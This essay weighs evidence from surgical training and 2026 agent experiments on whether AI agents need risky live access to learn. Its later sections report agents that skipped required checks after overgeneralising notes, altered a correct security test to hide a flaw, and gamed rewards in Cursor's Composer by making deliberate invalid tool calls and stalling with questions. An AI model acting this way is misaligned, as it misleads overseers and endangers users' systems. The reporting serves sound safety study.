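A large British study shows why it is hard to measure what the supervisor contributes. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026) compared operations by consultants (fully qualified senior surgeons) with operations by residents. It counted a resident as supervised if a consultant was in the operating theater. The table shows the percentage of patients who had each outcome within four months.

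| Outcome | Consultant operated | Resident, supervised | Resident, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 12.5% | 12.9% | 11.5% |
| Another operation | 2.6% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Blood transfusion | 5.9% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Acute kidney injury | 2.7% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Heart attack | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

The supervised residents in the table probably had worse results because consultants stay for the difficult cases. Their patients were sicker to begin with. For example, 9.3% had renal failure, compared with 6.1% of the unsupervised residents' patients. Most of the pattern remained after Goh and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but hospital records do not contain everything a consultant notices about a patient.

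The same problem makes trainees look better than experts in some studies. *Supervised training of laparoscopic colorectal cancer resections* cites a meta-analysis of 8,845 bowel operations by experts and 5,499 by trainees, in which the odds of a leak were 28% lower for the trainees. *Trainee performance in radical gastrectomy and its effect on outcomes*, a study of stomach cancer surgery, gives two likely reasons. Trainers may keep the harder patients for themselves, and they may take over when a trainee gets into trouble, so the complication is counted against the trainer. The hospital in that study kept no record of how often this happened.

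A randomized trial could separate these effects, but nobody seems close to running one. *Association between surgeon grade and implant survival following hip and knee replacement* estimates that a fair comparison of trainees and consultants in joint replacement would need 6,400 patients and ten years of follow-up. Even in such a trial, trainers would want to choose suitable patients and adjust their supervision to each trainee.

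The studies do support the arrangement as a whole, in which a senior surgeon selects the case, watches the trainee and can step in. This resembles having a reviewer approve an agent's actions, except that the senior surgeon can take over partway through an operation, while a reviewer who has approved a bad delete command may be unable to stop it.

### Practice before the first patient

Surgeons can learn some skills on simulators, from plastic models to virtual reality. *Transferability of Simulation-Based Training in Laparoscopic Surgeries* reviewed randomized trials of such practice and concluded that it helps in a real operating room. In one of these trials, Zendejas and colleagues assigned 50 surgeons who were learning keyhole hernia repair to a simulator course that required them to master the procedure, or to the usual mixture of self-study and live operations. The simulator group then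 operated faster and better, and its patients had fewer complications during and after surgery.

Most simulator trials provide weaker evidence than a reduction in complications. *Randomized Controlled Trials*, an earlier review of trials published up to May 2014, found 21 studies with measured learning outcomes. Thirteen of them measured how long a task took, and only seven measured errors. The review concluded that "specific skills" can carry over to the operating room, which is a narrower claim than saying a simulator can fully train a surgeon.

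These trials test whether practice on a simulator gives learners a better start with patients, and the learners then keep improving as they operate on patients. The trials don't measure what share of a surgeon's learning a simulator can replace. A hernia trial with 50 surgeons also can't show whether simulators could replace much of the learning in prostate surgery, where the learning curve runs to 250 operations.

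Some of the remaining benefits of live practice are hard to reproduce in a simulator. *The impact of surgical simulation on patient outcomes* (Meling and Meling, 2020) describes authenticity as the main benefit of the traditional apprenticeship, because the trainee experiences all the concerns, pressures and emotions of real surgery. An expert can also teach during the operation. A supervised trainee gets both benefits, so they are reasons for live practice but not for unsupervised practice.

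### Learning from failure

A company might accept some failures because it expects to learn more from them than from successes. The best-known support for this is Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), which found that organizations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. One plausible reason is that people investigate failures much more thoroughly. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the commission that investigated the 2003 breakup of the space shuttle Columbia examined 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews. Madsen does not recommend seeking out disasters. According to Morgan's *Learning From Failed Attempts*, he advises organizations to learn from smaller, less damaging mistakes.

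*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) found a different pattern among individual surgeons. It analyzed 6,516 heart bypass operations that 71 Massachusetts surgeons performed with a new technique over ten years, and counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in the hospital. Surgeons' performance improved by 46% with an increase of one standard deviation in their own past successes, and declined by 76% with the same increase in their own past failures. It also improved by 37.5% with a similar increase in failures by colleagues at the same hospital, but this finding was only weakly significant.

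KC and colleagues explain this with attribution theory, a psychological theory of how people explain events. People tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or a difficult case, and other people's failures on what those people did. So a surgeon may look for lessons in a colleague's failure but not in their own. If this is right, it weakens the case for risky access, because reports of other people's accidents are one of the safer ways to learn. A more mundane explanation for part of the result is that some surgeons began to take patients who were sicker in ways the records missed, and therefore had more deaths both earlier and later.

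The evidence on failure also has a statistical problem. Many of these studies, including the two above, predict the next result from the numbers of past successes and past failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tried this method on random data in which nobody learned anything, and it still produced strong evidence of learning from failure.

Suppose that one patient in a hundred dies purely by chance. Each run of successes ends with a death, so the death always comes when the surgeon's count of successes is at its highest for that run. If the method compares only moments with the same number of past failures, successes will therefore appear to make failure more likely. Both counts rise over time, so past failures must then appear protective to offset this. The usual significance tests also indicate a real effect far too often.

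Bennett and Snyder then applied the method to real liver transplants. Past deaths seemed to protect later patients, but the apparent benefit was only about half as large as the one the method produced in random data. With a better method that looks only at the most recent operations, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure. If a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at the same center was slightly more likely to die that soon too. The better method would miss lessons that take years to have an effect, and the records did not identify individual surgeons.

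The critique makes the rocket result doubtful, because the error pushes in the same direction as the finding. It does less damage to the finding that heart surgeons did worse after their own failures, since the error would push that result in the opposite direction, but the significance tests are still unreliable. The heart study also calls for caution because Gino co-authored it. Bazerman, Minson and colleagues report in *About 'Many Co-Authors'* that in 2023 Harvard requested the retraction of four other articles she had co-authored, over concerns about data tampering. Gino denies wrongdoing.

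Close observation of workplaces also gives little reason to expect people to learn from failure automatically. Bennett and Snyder quote a study in which Tucker and Edmondson observed nurses dealing with frequent failures in hospital processes and found that the hospitals were not learning from them.

### Who pays for training, and how long it lasts

Even when people do learn, their employer may not benefit. The economist Gary Becker, in *Human Capital* (1964), distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at any employer, from specific training, which is useful only at the current one. Suppose an engineer learns to write better database queries, a skill that makes the engineer worth $30,000 a year more to other companies as well. The employer must raise the engineer's salary by about $30,000 or risk losing them, so it has little reason to pay for the training. In Becker's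 theory, trainees pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn.

If the engineer has instead learned which of the company's own tables are fragile, no other company will pay for that knowledge. The employer can keep part of the gain, so it is willing to pay part of the cost. It also has a reason to share the gain with the engineer, because the knowledge becomes worthless to both of them if the engineer leaves. Employers pay for more general training than the theory predicts, partly because people don't always change jobs when offered more pay.

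Becker's distinction also helps show which lessons might need live access. Anyone with the right equipment can teach a general skill, and surgical simulators are mostly used for this. Specific knowledge has to come from the company's own systems and people, though not necessarily from its live database.

Skills also fade, even if nobody leaves. 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news service, summarizes a study of 17 surgeons who performed keyhole repairs of a heart valve. They needed between 75 and 125 operations to learn the procedure, and then had to do more than one a week to maintain their results.

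Whole organizations lose skills too. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied American shipyards in the Second World War and found that knowledge gained from production faded quickly, so the number of ships a yard had built overstated its remaining skill. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found a similar pattern at Lockheed, which needed more labor for each TriStar airliner after it cut production. Layoffs and reassignments probably explain part of this, because experienced workers took their skills with them. Teaching hospitals lose experienced trainees every summer, but their permanent staff stay, which may be one reason the July effect is so hard to find.

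The prostate and esophagus results show that live work makes people much better at difficult tasks. But the evidence that trainees can do this work without harming many patients comes almost entirely from hospitals where a senior colleague was present or close by, so it supports supervised access and gives no comparable support for leaving a beginner alone with a patient. Trainees now do some of their early learning on simulators, especially learning to handle instruments. Nobody has measured how many of a surgeon's first 250 prostate operations simulators could replace, so even for surgeons, we don't know how much of the learning requires live work.

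## Experiments with agents that keep notes on their work

Researchers can test what an agent gains from its notes by running the same model with and without them. The model's weights stay fixed during use and the agent stores its lessons in files, so any difference beyond chance comes from the notes. A similar test is impossible with surgeons, because nobody can erase what they have learned and have them repeat their first 250 operations. Several teams ran this test on agents in 2026, almost always in simulated workplaces where mistakes hurt nobody.

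### From a finished task to a stored rule

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested an agent on 97 simulated banking tasks. In each task the agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and uses tools to change records in a database. It has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 documents. The agent learns in five steps:

1. It handles the customer's request.
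2. The test software compares the final database with the correct one and gives an outcome verdict, which is only whether the task succeeded. In one version of the experiment, the agent also receives a correction after each failure, listing the right actions.
3. The agent writes a rule of the form "when this situation arises, then do this". If it has failed and received only a verdict, it writes what to avoid, since it doesn't know what would have worked.
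4. The memory store filters out duplicates and poor entries and saves the rest.
5. In a later conversation, the agent searches the store, and if it finds a relevant rule it may follow it.

The agent attempted each task four times, with a new conversation each time. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No notes | Notes from verdicts | Notes from corrections | The other model's notes |
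|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

The figures for verdicts and corrections include the first attempt, when the agent had no notes on the task, so they understate how much it learned. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on its first attempt and 23 on its fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Corrections mattered most on the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without notes. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, but only 5 with verdicts.

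Agents that solved a task once did not always solve it again. Mistral Large repeated its successes on the next attempt 88% of the time with notes from verdicts, 65% with notes from corrections, and 61% without notes. The rate with corrections may have been lower than with verdicts because corrections let it solve harder tasks that it could solve only sometimes. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its successes 83% of the time with notes from corrections and 70% without notes.

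A company would probably see smaller gains, because the verdicts and corrections in these experiments were always right, while real customers' complaints are sometimes wrong. Tablan and colleagues also ran each condition only once. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory store they tested, but they have released their data and code.

The agent also repeated the same 97 tasks, and its notes seem to have helped only with the repeats. It attempted every task once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round its store held lessons from most of the other tasks. Its first attempts were still about as successful as those of an agent without notes. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each banking task depends on its own rule. If so, N in the break-even test would include only later tasks that closely resemble earlier ones.

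Correcting an agent also requires someone who already knows the right answer, though that person may not know which rule the agent lacks. The agent's failure shows which rule is missing, but a failure in an isolated copy would have shown that too.

### Giving one model's notes to another

If notes worked only for the model that wrote them, a company would lose most of its lessons whenever it changed models. Tablan and colleagues therefore gave Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each other's finished notes. Both models improved, and Mistral Large did better with Claude Sonnet 5's notes than with its own. The borrowed notes had the advantage of being complete from the first attempt, but Mistral Large reached only 24% with its own notes even on its fourth attempt.

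The weaker model's notes helped the stronger one, which is more surprising. But when Mistral Large failed a task, it had to copy the correct actions into its rule word for word, so much of what it passed on was the benchmark's own answers to the same 97 tasks. The experiment is good evidence that different models can use the same written rule, but weaker evidence that one model can discover something useful to another.

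Other experiments suggest that notes transfer better between models than between tasks. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B with each other's notes. The models often did better with borrowed notes than with none, although some borrowed notes worked less well than the model's own. Using notes on a different set of questions hurt performance more than giving them to a different model. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), notes from other environments helped agents fix software bugs but made them worse at using AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps.

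General advice seems to transfer best between tasks. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, gave coding agents notes from other kinds of programming work, which raised average success on six benchmarks by 3.7 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from habits such as inspecting the code first and checking the result, while records of exact commands often misled the agent. This limits the case for risky access, because a company could learn such habits almost anywhere. The lessons it can learn only from its own systems are also the most likely to stop applying when those systems change.

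### How many notes help

In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM (2026) tested whether notes help agents with new tasks. Each model collected its own lessons from one set of AppWorld tasks, merged similar ones into guidelines, and then attempted 168 different tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of these without guidelines and 89.3% with all 191 of its guidelines. GLM-5 completed 87.5% with or without its 72 guidelines. The weaker gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, but reached 55.4% with a selection of about 29.

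The gain for DeepSeek-V3.2 is more certain than the advantage of giving gpt-oss-120b fewer notes. When the team repeated the same DeepSeek run, about 32 of the 168 tasks switched between success and failure, although the total number of successes barely changed. The team therefore treats differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 16 tasks from its notes. For gpt-oss-120b, the selected guidelines beat the full set by only seven tasks, and the team chose the best selection after seeing the test results.

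Of the 191 guidelines that helped DeepSeek-V3.2, 144 came from one task each. When the team had the model condense everything into 12 rules, the gain shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 2.9. If real work is similar, a short trial of live access may miss many useful lessons because each arises rarely. A company could also collect rare lessons in a sandbox, at much lower cost per task, but only if it can think of the situations that produce them.

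### A popular rule that was wrong

Each of IBM's guidelines records how many lessons it merges, and the team expected that agents could trust a guideline supported by many tasks. One such guideline covered long lists, which the simulated apps return one page at a time. It told the agent to keep requesting pages until one had fewer items than the page limit. This works if the agent knows the limit, but the agent assumed it was 20 when the default was 5.

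Suppose the list has 12 items, which arrive in pages of 5, 5 and 2. The agent receives the first five, concludes that this is the last page because it has fewer than 20 items, and stops without seeing the other seven. The rule made the agent fail a task that it had completed without notes. The IBM team rewrote the rule by hand, telling the agent to set the page limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. The agent then completed that task again, and success on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%.

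Such a rule could do serious harm in a live database. An agent that checked a customer's invoices this way might look at five paid ones, miss an unpaid sixth and delete the account. Counting the lessons that support a rule is a poor safeguard because the same model wrote them all and could make the same wrong inference each time. Jayaram and colleagues say they would not let an agent maintain its own notes unattended without some signal of whether a note is correct or current.

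### Whether notes prevent a repeat

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports one of the better results on whether notes stop an agent from repeating a mistake. Once an agent had repaired a mistake and saved the lesson, 76.9% of the repairs still worked the second time it met the task and 67.3% the third time, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for an agent that simply retried. The notes clearly helped, but almost a quarter of the repairs failed at the next encounter, which would be too high a rate if the mistake were deleting a database.

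Other studies found less benefit. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, gave an agent a second try at 181 failed attempts to fix software bugs. A plain retry succeeded 29.8% of the time. Adding some record of the failure raised the success rate by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, but none of the gains was statistically significant, and a written lesson did no better than the raw transcript. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes an agent that saved lessons as it worked through 500 tasks. It failed 142 of them, and after 81% of those failures, it made at least one similar mistake.

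Agents also ignore correct notes. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), an agent retrieved notes containing the right value in 55 test cases but acted on it in only 30. *MetaAct* (2026) tested an agent in a simulated online shop. Stating a rule in the agent's instructions left the violation rate almost unchanged, at about 40%, whereas code that enforced the rule stopped the forbidden actions.

The longest record from real use comes from a single person. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) reports 118 failures, logged mostly over six weeks, by agents that maintained a collection of personal files. Six were destructive or risky actions. After the fix, one of these recurred, one did not, and there was too little time or evidence to judge the other four.

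Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five of the failures in isolated copies, with and without their fixes. A code check stopped the agent from leaving outdated counts in the documentation, a mistake it made in all three runs without the check. A written rule about estimating how long a task would take made no difference on an older model. Another fix was a hook to block a destructive command that an agent had used to wipe unsaved notes. The newer model never tried that command in six runs, so the replay could not show whether the hook was still needed.

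With three runs per condition, these results are only suggestive, but they agree with *MetaAct* that code is more reliable than a written rule. They also fit Anthropic's observation that fixes can become outdated as models improve.

### Notes that decay or mislead

Agents often rewrite their notes to keep them short, which can make the notes less useful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 repeatedly summarize correct solutions to a set of visual puzzles. The model solved 58.5% of 33 such puzzles on average without notes, but only 38.5% with notes that had been through ten passes of rewriting. On a smaller set, summarizing all the solutions at once did not lower the score, so the repeated rewriting seems to have caused the drop. Newer models that managed their own notes improved at first, then declined too. Claude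 Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without notes to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 steps.

Keeping the original records alongside an agent's notes helps reduce failures. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent reliably solved without notes. An AI judge traced 52% of them to a note the agent had followed, most often because the note was wrong. Letting the agent look up the past run behind each note cut its failures on tasks it could already do from 6.5% to 4.5%. Notes that were correct when written can also go out of date. According to *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), agents may act on an outdated note even when they also have the right answer available.

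Notes from harmless work can make an agent more dangerous once it has risky access. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during small chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and the agents noted this. In later sessions, the agents faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details, where they should have asked the user or run a check first. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of cases, depending on the kind of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without notes, both did so in fewer than 1%.

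Much of the problem arose when the agents wrote the notes. If a user said "you don't need to keep asking me" about one file, the agent might write a note that it should never ask before acting. AI judges rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than the user's instruction. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rates don't predict how often this would happen in an ordinary company.

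The same team found that a legitimate way of working could become a harmful habit. Agents first repaired outdated software tests and made notes on how they did it. Later they met a correct test that had caught a flaw that gave unknown users administrator rights. In 33 of 60 runs with notes, the agents changed the test so that it no longer detected the flaw. They did this in none of the 15 runs without notes.

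Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar effect in seven models. After the agents collected notes from harmless tasks only, they carried out harmful requests more often. On one test of web browsing, the rate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 17% to 23%. Adding notes about past refusals reduced the problem but made agents refuse some harmless requests too.

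Notes can also carry the effects of a malicious request into later work. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, mixed malicious tasks with harmless ones and let agents save what they had done as reusable skills. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, the agent later did harm during a harmless task in a new session. The team's safeguard cut the rate of such harm from 21.3% to 4.0%. Risky access therefore adds another danger if outsiders can send the agent requests, because one successful attack may also damage later tasks.

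### Practice before the first real task

Most of these gains came from simulations, in which no agent had risky access. They show that agents can learn from feedback, but give no evidence that it has to come from risky access. *PREPING* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn without any users' tasks. In its system, one model invents practice tasks and another attempts them in the test environment. A third rejects impossible tasks so that the agent doesn't learn from them. The agent's notes are ready before the first user's request arrives. The table compares these notes with those an agent builds while working on users' tasks.

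| Benchmark | No notes | Notes from practice | Notes from users' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 53.1% | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| BFCL v3 (calling software functions) | 33.8% | 53.1% | 51.6% |
| MCP-Universe (real tool servers) | 32.1% | 37.5% | 41.2% |

Practice produced 94% as much gain as users' tasks did on AppWorld, more than 100% on BFCL v3 and 59% on MCP-Universe. The practice had to be well organized, since an agent that explored AppWorld at random reached a success rate of only 54.7%.

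If the same proportions held for the company with the live database, the live-only share u would be about 0.06, zero or 0.41. All three are below 0.83, the share at which 1,000 tasks with free access break even. Only 0.41 would justify the short trial of 100 tasks, which breaks even at about 0.10.

These estimates could be too low. Choi and colleagues tested the agents in the same environment where they had practiced, whereas a company's isolated copy never matches the real environment exactly. The "users" were also part of the benchmark, so they could not teach anything that only real customers would reveal. Even so, on AppWorld, an agent that practiced first and then kept learning from users' tasks reached 76.3%, about six points more than with practice alone. A company could let its agent keep learning this way while a person approves each action.

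Practice in a sandbox is risky if agents generalize as they did in *The Memory Trap*. Deleting records without asking is harmless in a copy of the system, but an agent might save it in its notes as a normal way to work. The company would need to review the notes before giving the agent access to the live system.

IBM's paper includes one lesson from a product in use. An assistant on the company's watsonx Orchestrate platform called the expense submission tool twice for one claim, because on the first try it hadn't converted the receipt to a supported format. For a later claim by another employee, it retrieved a note about the problem, converted the receipt and submitted the claim once. Repeated submissions can lead to duplicate payments, so this is close to learning from risky access. But the assistant could have learned the same lesson from a test copy of the expense system that rejected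 the same file formats.

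## Training the model itself on feedback from use

Training a model on its users' feedback changes how it behaves even if it has no notes, ignores them or never opens them. At least one developer has begun training a commercial product this way, and experiments now give a rough idea of how much of the benefit depends on live feedback.

### From a user's reaction to new weights

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and its weights determine how likely each token is to come next. In reinforcement learning, the developer turns the result of an attempt into a number called the reward. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in well-rewarded attempts slightly more likely and those in badly rewarded attempts slightly less likely.

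Users rarely give an agent's work a numerical score, so the developer has to infer one from their behavior. For example, the developer can count it as a good result when a programmer keeps the code an agent wrote, and as a bad result when a user replies with annoyance.

A single reward tells the developer little, since 0.5 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Many methods therefore have the model attempt the same task several times and compare the results:

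advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose seven attempts score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.13, so the best attempt has an advantage of about +1.5 and the worst about −1.5. Training makes the model more likely to work as it did in the best attempt and less likely to work as it did in the worst.

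A deployed agent seldom gets seven attempts at the same task. A user who asks for a spreadsheet looks at the first one and moves on, and doesn't want to grade six more. On a live database, the first attempt may also delete a table that the second needs.

### Seven more attempts in isolated copies

In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a way around this problem. They built DEAL, a testbed of 4,200 office and AI research tasks that share files and skills, so that lessons from one task can help with later ones. In one office task, the agent finds spreadsheets on customer retention, analyzes them and delivers a workbook. In many of the research tasks, it checks a paper's claims against the paper's code.

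The agent gets one live attempt at each task, then receives one score and one written comment. The "user" giving this feedback is another language model with a hidden checklist. In the main experiments, the agent ran on Gemma4-E4B-IT, a model small enough for a company to run on its own machines.

The team's method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, has five steps:

1. The software saves a copy of the agent's files before the live attempt.
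2. The agent makes its live attempt, delivers the result and receives the feedback.
3. A copy of the original, untrained model reads the task, the live attempt and the feedback. It then writes a rubric, a list of criteria for judging attempts at this task.
4. The agent attempts the task seven more times in isolated copies of the saved files, without seeing the feedback. The untrained model scores each attempt three times against the rubric, and the middle score normally becomes the reward.
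5. The training software compares the seven rewards with one another and adjusts the weights.

The live attempt influences the rubric, but the model does not train on it directly. Tan and colleagues left it out because the model tends to give higher scores than the user does, so a good live attempt can look poor beside seven scored by the model. In a sample of 100 tasks, mixing the two kinds of score made 29 of the 54 live attempts that were clearly better than average appear worse than average.

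The table compares this method with training on live attempts alone and with two ways of keeping notes. CASCADE retrieves past successes as examples, and EvoSkill turns feedback into written skills. The first two columns of figures show the average change in live scores, in points out of 100, compared with the same model without learning. The last two show scores on 200 new tasks of each kind after learning ended.

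| Method | Research, live | Office, live | Research, new tasks | Office, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 0 | 21.30 | 40.24 |
| Notes: EvoSkill | −1.07 | −6.50 | 26.90 | 40.90 |
| Notes: CASCADE | +2.49 | +0.92 | 24.93 | 45.59 |
| Weights: live attempts only | +5.63 | −0.44 | 36.95 | 44.54 |
| Weights: seven extra attempts | +10.66 | +4.54 | 41.22 | 46.81 |

The extra attempts take more computing, but that does not explain the whole advantage on research tasks. When Tan and colleagues trained the live-only method for longer, so that it used a similar amount of computing, its score on new research tasks rose only to 38.40. The number of extra attempts also mattered. The method scored 33.92 with three extra attempts and 36.51 with five, instead of seven, and both scores were slightly worse than training on live attempts alone.

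The results do not show that storing lessons in a model's weights is generally better than storing them in notes. CASCADE came within about a point of the best method on new office tasks, and small models make poor use of notes. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-9B wrote skills but opened them less than 1% of the time, and it scored about as well as it did without any. The stronger GLM-5.2 opened its own skills 80% of the time, and its score rose from 81.1 to 87.5.

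### When extra attempts help

Extra attempts are useful only if the model can tell which ones are good. Tan and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring of K attempts gives a better result on average than making a single attempt, provided that:

C₁ − C_K > 2ε

C₁ is how far a single attempt falls short of the best possible result, on average, and C_K is how far the best of K attempts falls short. The left side is therefore what the agent gains by making K attempts instead of one. On the right, ε is the largest error in the scores, excluding any error that affects every attempt at the task equally, since that doesn't change which attempt scores highest. The factor of 2 arises because the model might score the best attempt too low by ε and a worse one too high by ε, and so choose an attempt that is up to 2ε worse.

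In the sample of 100 research tasks, the average attempt deserved a score of 29.9 and the best of seven deserved 60.1. The difference of about 30 points is enough to satisfy the condition if no score was wrong by more than 15. The attempts that the model rated highest deserved 50.2 on average when its rubric drew on live feedback, and 44.1 when the rubric drew only on the task description. The proof covers only picking one attempt, so the evidence that training on all seven works comes from the experiment.

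The condition also suggests where the method would fail. If an agent never checks for unpaid invoices before deleting inactive accounts, seven attempts are no better than one. If it checks in one attempt, but the rubric rewards deleting every inactive account, that attempt will get the lowest score and training will discourage checking. The method can work here only if someone knows about the invoices or the copy of the system reveals them.

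### How much depended on live feedback

Tan and colleagues also trained the model with seven isolated attempts and a rubric based on the task alone. This version scored 37.39 on new research tasks, while the version that used live feedback scored 41.22 and the untrained model scored 21.30. Live feedback therefore accounts for 3.83 of the 19.92 points gained, or 19%.

If the same proportion held for the company with the live database, u would be about 0.19. That is too low to justify free access for 1,000 tasks but high enough to justify the 100-task trial.

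The 19% is a rough estimate because Tan and colleagues report only one run without live feedback. The difference is probably real, since a second run with live feedback and a different order of tasks scored 40.66. On a separate benchmark of 80 research tasks, the two runs with live feedback scored 38.60 and 37.50, and the run without it scored 37.25.

Live feedback helped most when the task description left out something the user wanted. In one task, the agent had to check whether a program matched the method in a paper. From the description alone, the model wrote a rubric that rewarded the agent for finding the expected values, even where the program did not contain them. The user's comments led to a rubric that also accepted a well-supported finding that the program differed from the paper. The correlation between the model's ranking of seven attempts at the task and the correct ranking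 rose from −0.50 to 0.92.

But a user can provide this kind of information without giving the agent risky access. The version without live feedback lacked only the user's opinion of finished work, and users can judge a workbook just as well if the agent made it in an isolated copy. Perhaps almost none of the gain required risky access.

Real users might change the estimate. They know things that no checklist contains, which could make their feedback more valuable, but they also make mistakes. When Tan and colleagues replaced 80% of the comments with misleading ones, the model scored 28.95 after 320 tasks, barely better than its 28.23 without any feedback.

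### Training on real users at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor's software records how people respond to the current model and converts those responses into rewards. The company then calculates new weights, tests the new version to see whether it has become worse, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

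The speed helps because training works best on a model's own recent behavior, and reactions to an older version may be misleading. Each cycle needs billions of tokens of use because individual reactions are a noisy measure of quality.

Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Users of the new version kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error, or compare these gains with what the same effort would have achieved in simulation. So the figures show that live feedback can help, but we can't tell from them how much of the gain required it.

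They use live data because people are harder to simulate than computers. A developer can reproduce a programmer's files and tools faithfully, but a simulated programmer will not always react as a real one would. Some things can therefore plausibly be learned only from live use, but Tan and colleagues could not measure this because their users were simulated.

Even so, Cursor does much of its training offline. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained an existing model, Kimi K2.5, further on code and then used reinforcement learning on a large set of programming tasks. The agent makes several attempts at each task in isolated environments that imitate real sessions, with the same tools as the product.

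Cursor also gets realistic test tasks from its own engineers. Their requests to the agent have a median length of 390 characters, compared with medians of 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor examined. The engineers' requests therefore test whether an agent can work out what someone wants from a brief, incomplete description. A company can collect such requests from supervised use by its own staff.

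### How Composer gamed its rewards

A model trained on rewards may find ways to earn them without doing what they are meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. In the first of two cases that Jackson and colleagues describe, Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make an invalid tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because the failure then didn't count. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

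In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking them, and it edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work isn't done. The second case only partly supports this, because Cursor discovered the problem through its own monitoring.

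A reward that discourages questions would be more dangerous for an agent that can delete a database. Suppose that asking before each deletion annoys one user in 100, and that each annoyed reply lowers the agent's reward by one point. Suppose also that asking prevents a disaster once in 10,000 deletions. Asking then lowers the reward by an average of 0.01 points per deletion, so training will favor it only if the penalty for a disaster is more than 100 points. If the penalty for a lost database is one point, the same as for any annoyed reply, training will teach the agent to stop asking.

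### Whether the feedback needed dangerous access

Composer can run commands on users' computers, so it could do damage. The two signs of quality Cursor reports are whether users keep an edit and whether they complain. But a developer could collect both from an agent that works on a copy of the code and lets users choose which changes to merge.

OpenAI collected feedback on its coding agent, Codex, in a similar way. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it first launched the cloud version of Codex in an isolated environment without network access. Users said they wanted to choose how much access to allow, partly because the agent sometimes needed to install missing software. OpenAI then let them permit specific websites, or the whole internet, for each project. Feedback on the restricted version was enough to show where wider access would be useful.

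A developer needs to give an agent dangerous access only to get feedback about what happens after a dangerous action. For example, an agent might delete a table that nobody knew the payment system used, and the payment system might fail a week later. A copy of the database without the payment system would not reveal this. To learn from such failures through ordinary training, a developer would need many of them.

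### Training on accidents

Serious accidents are too rare to provide many examples. In DEAL, the first 100 pieces of feedback raised the score on new research tasks by less than a point, and most of the early improvement came between the 100th and 300th pieces. Accident data would accumulate much more slowly, since 1,000 live tasks in the running example produce half an accident on average.

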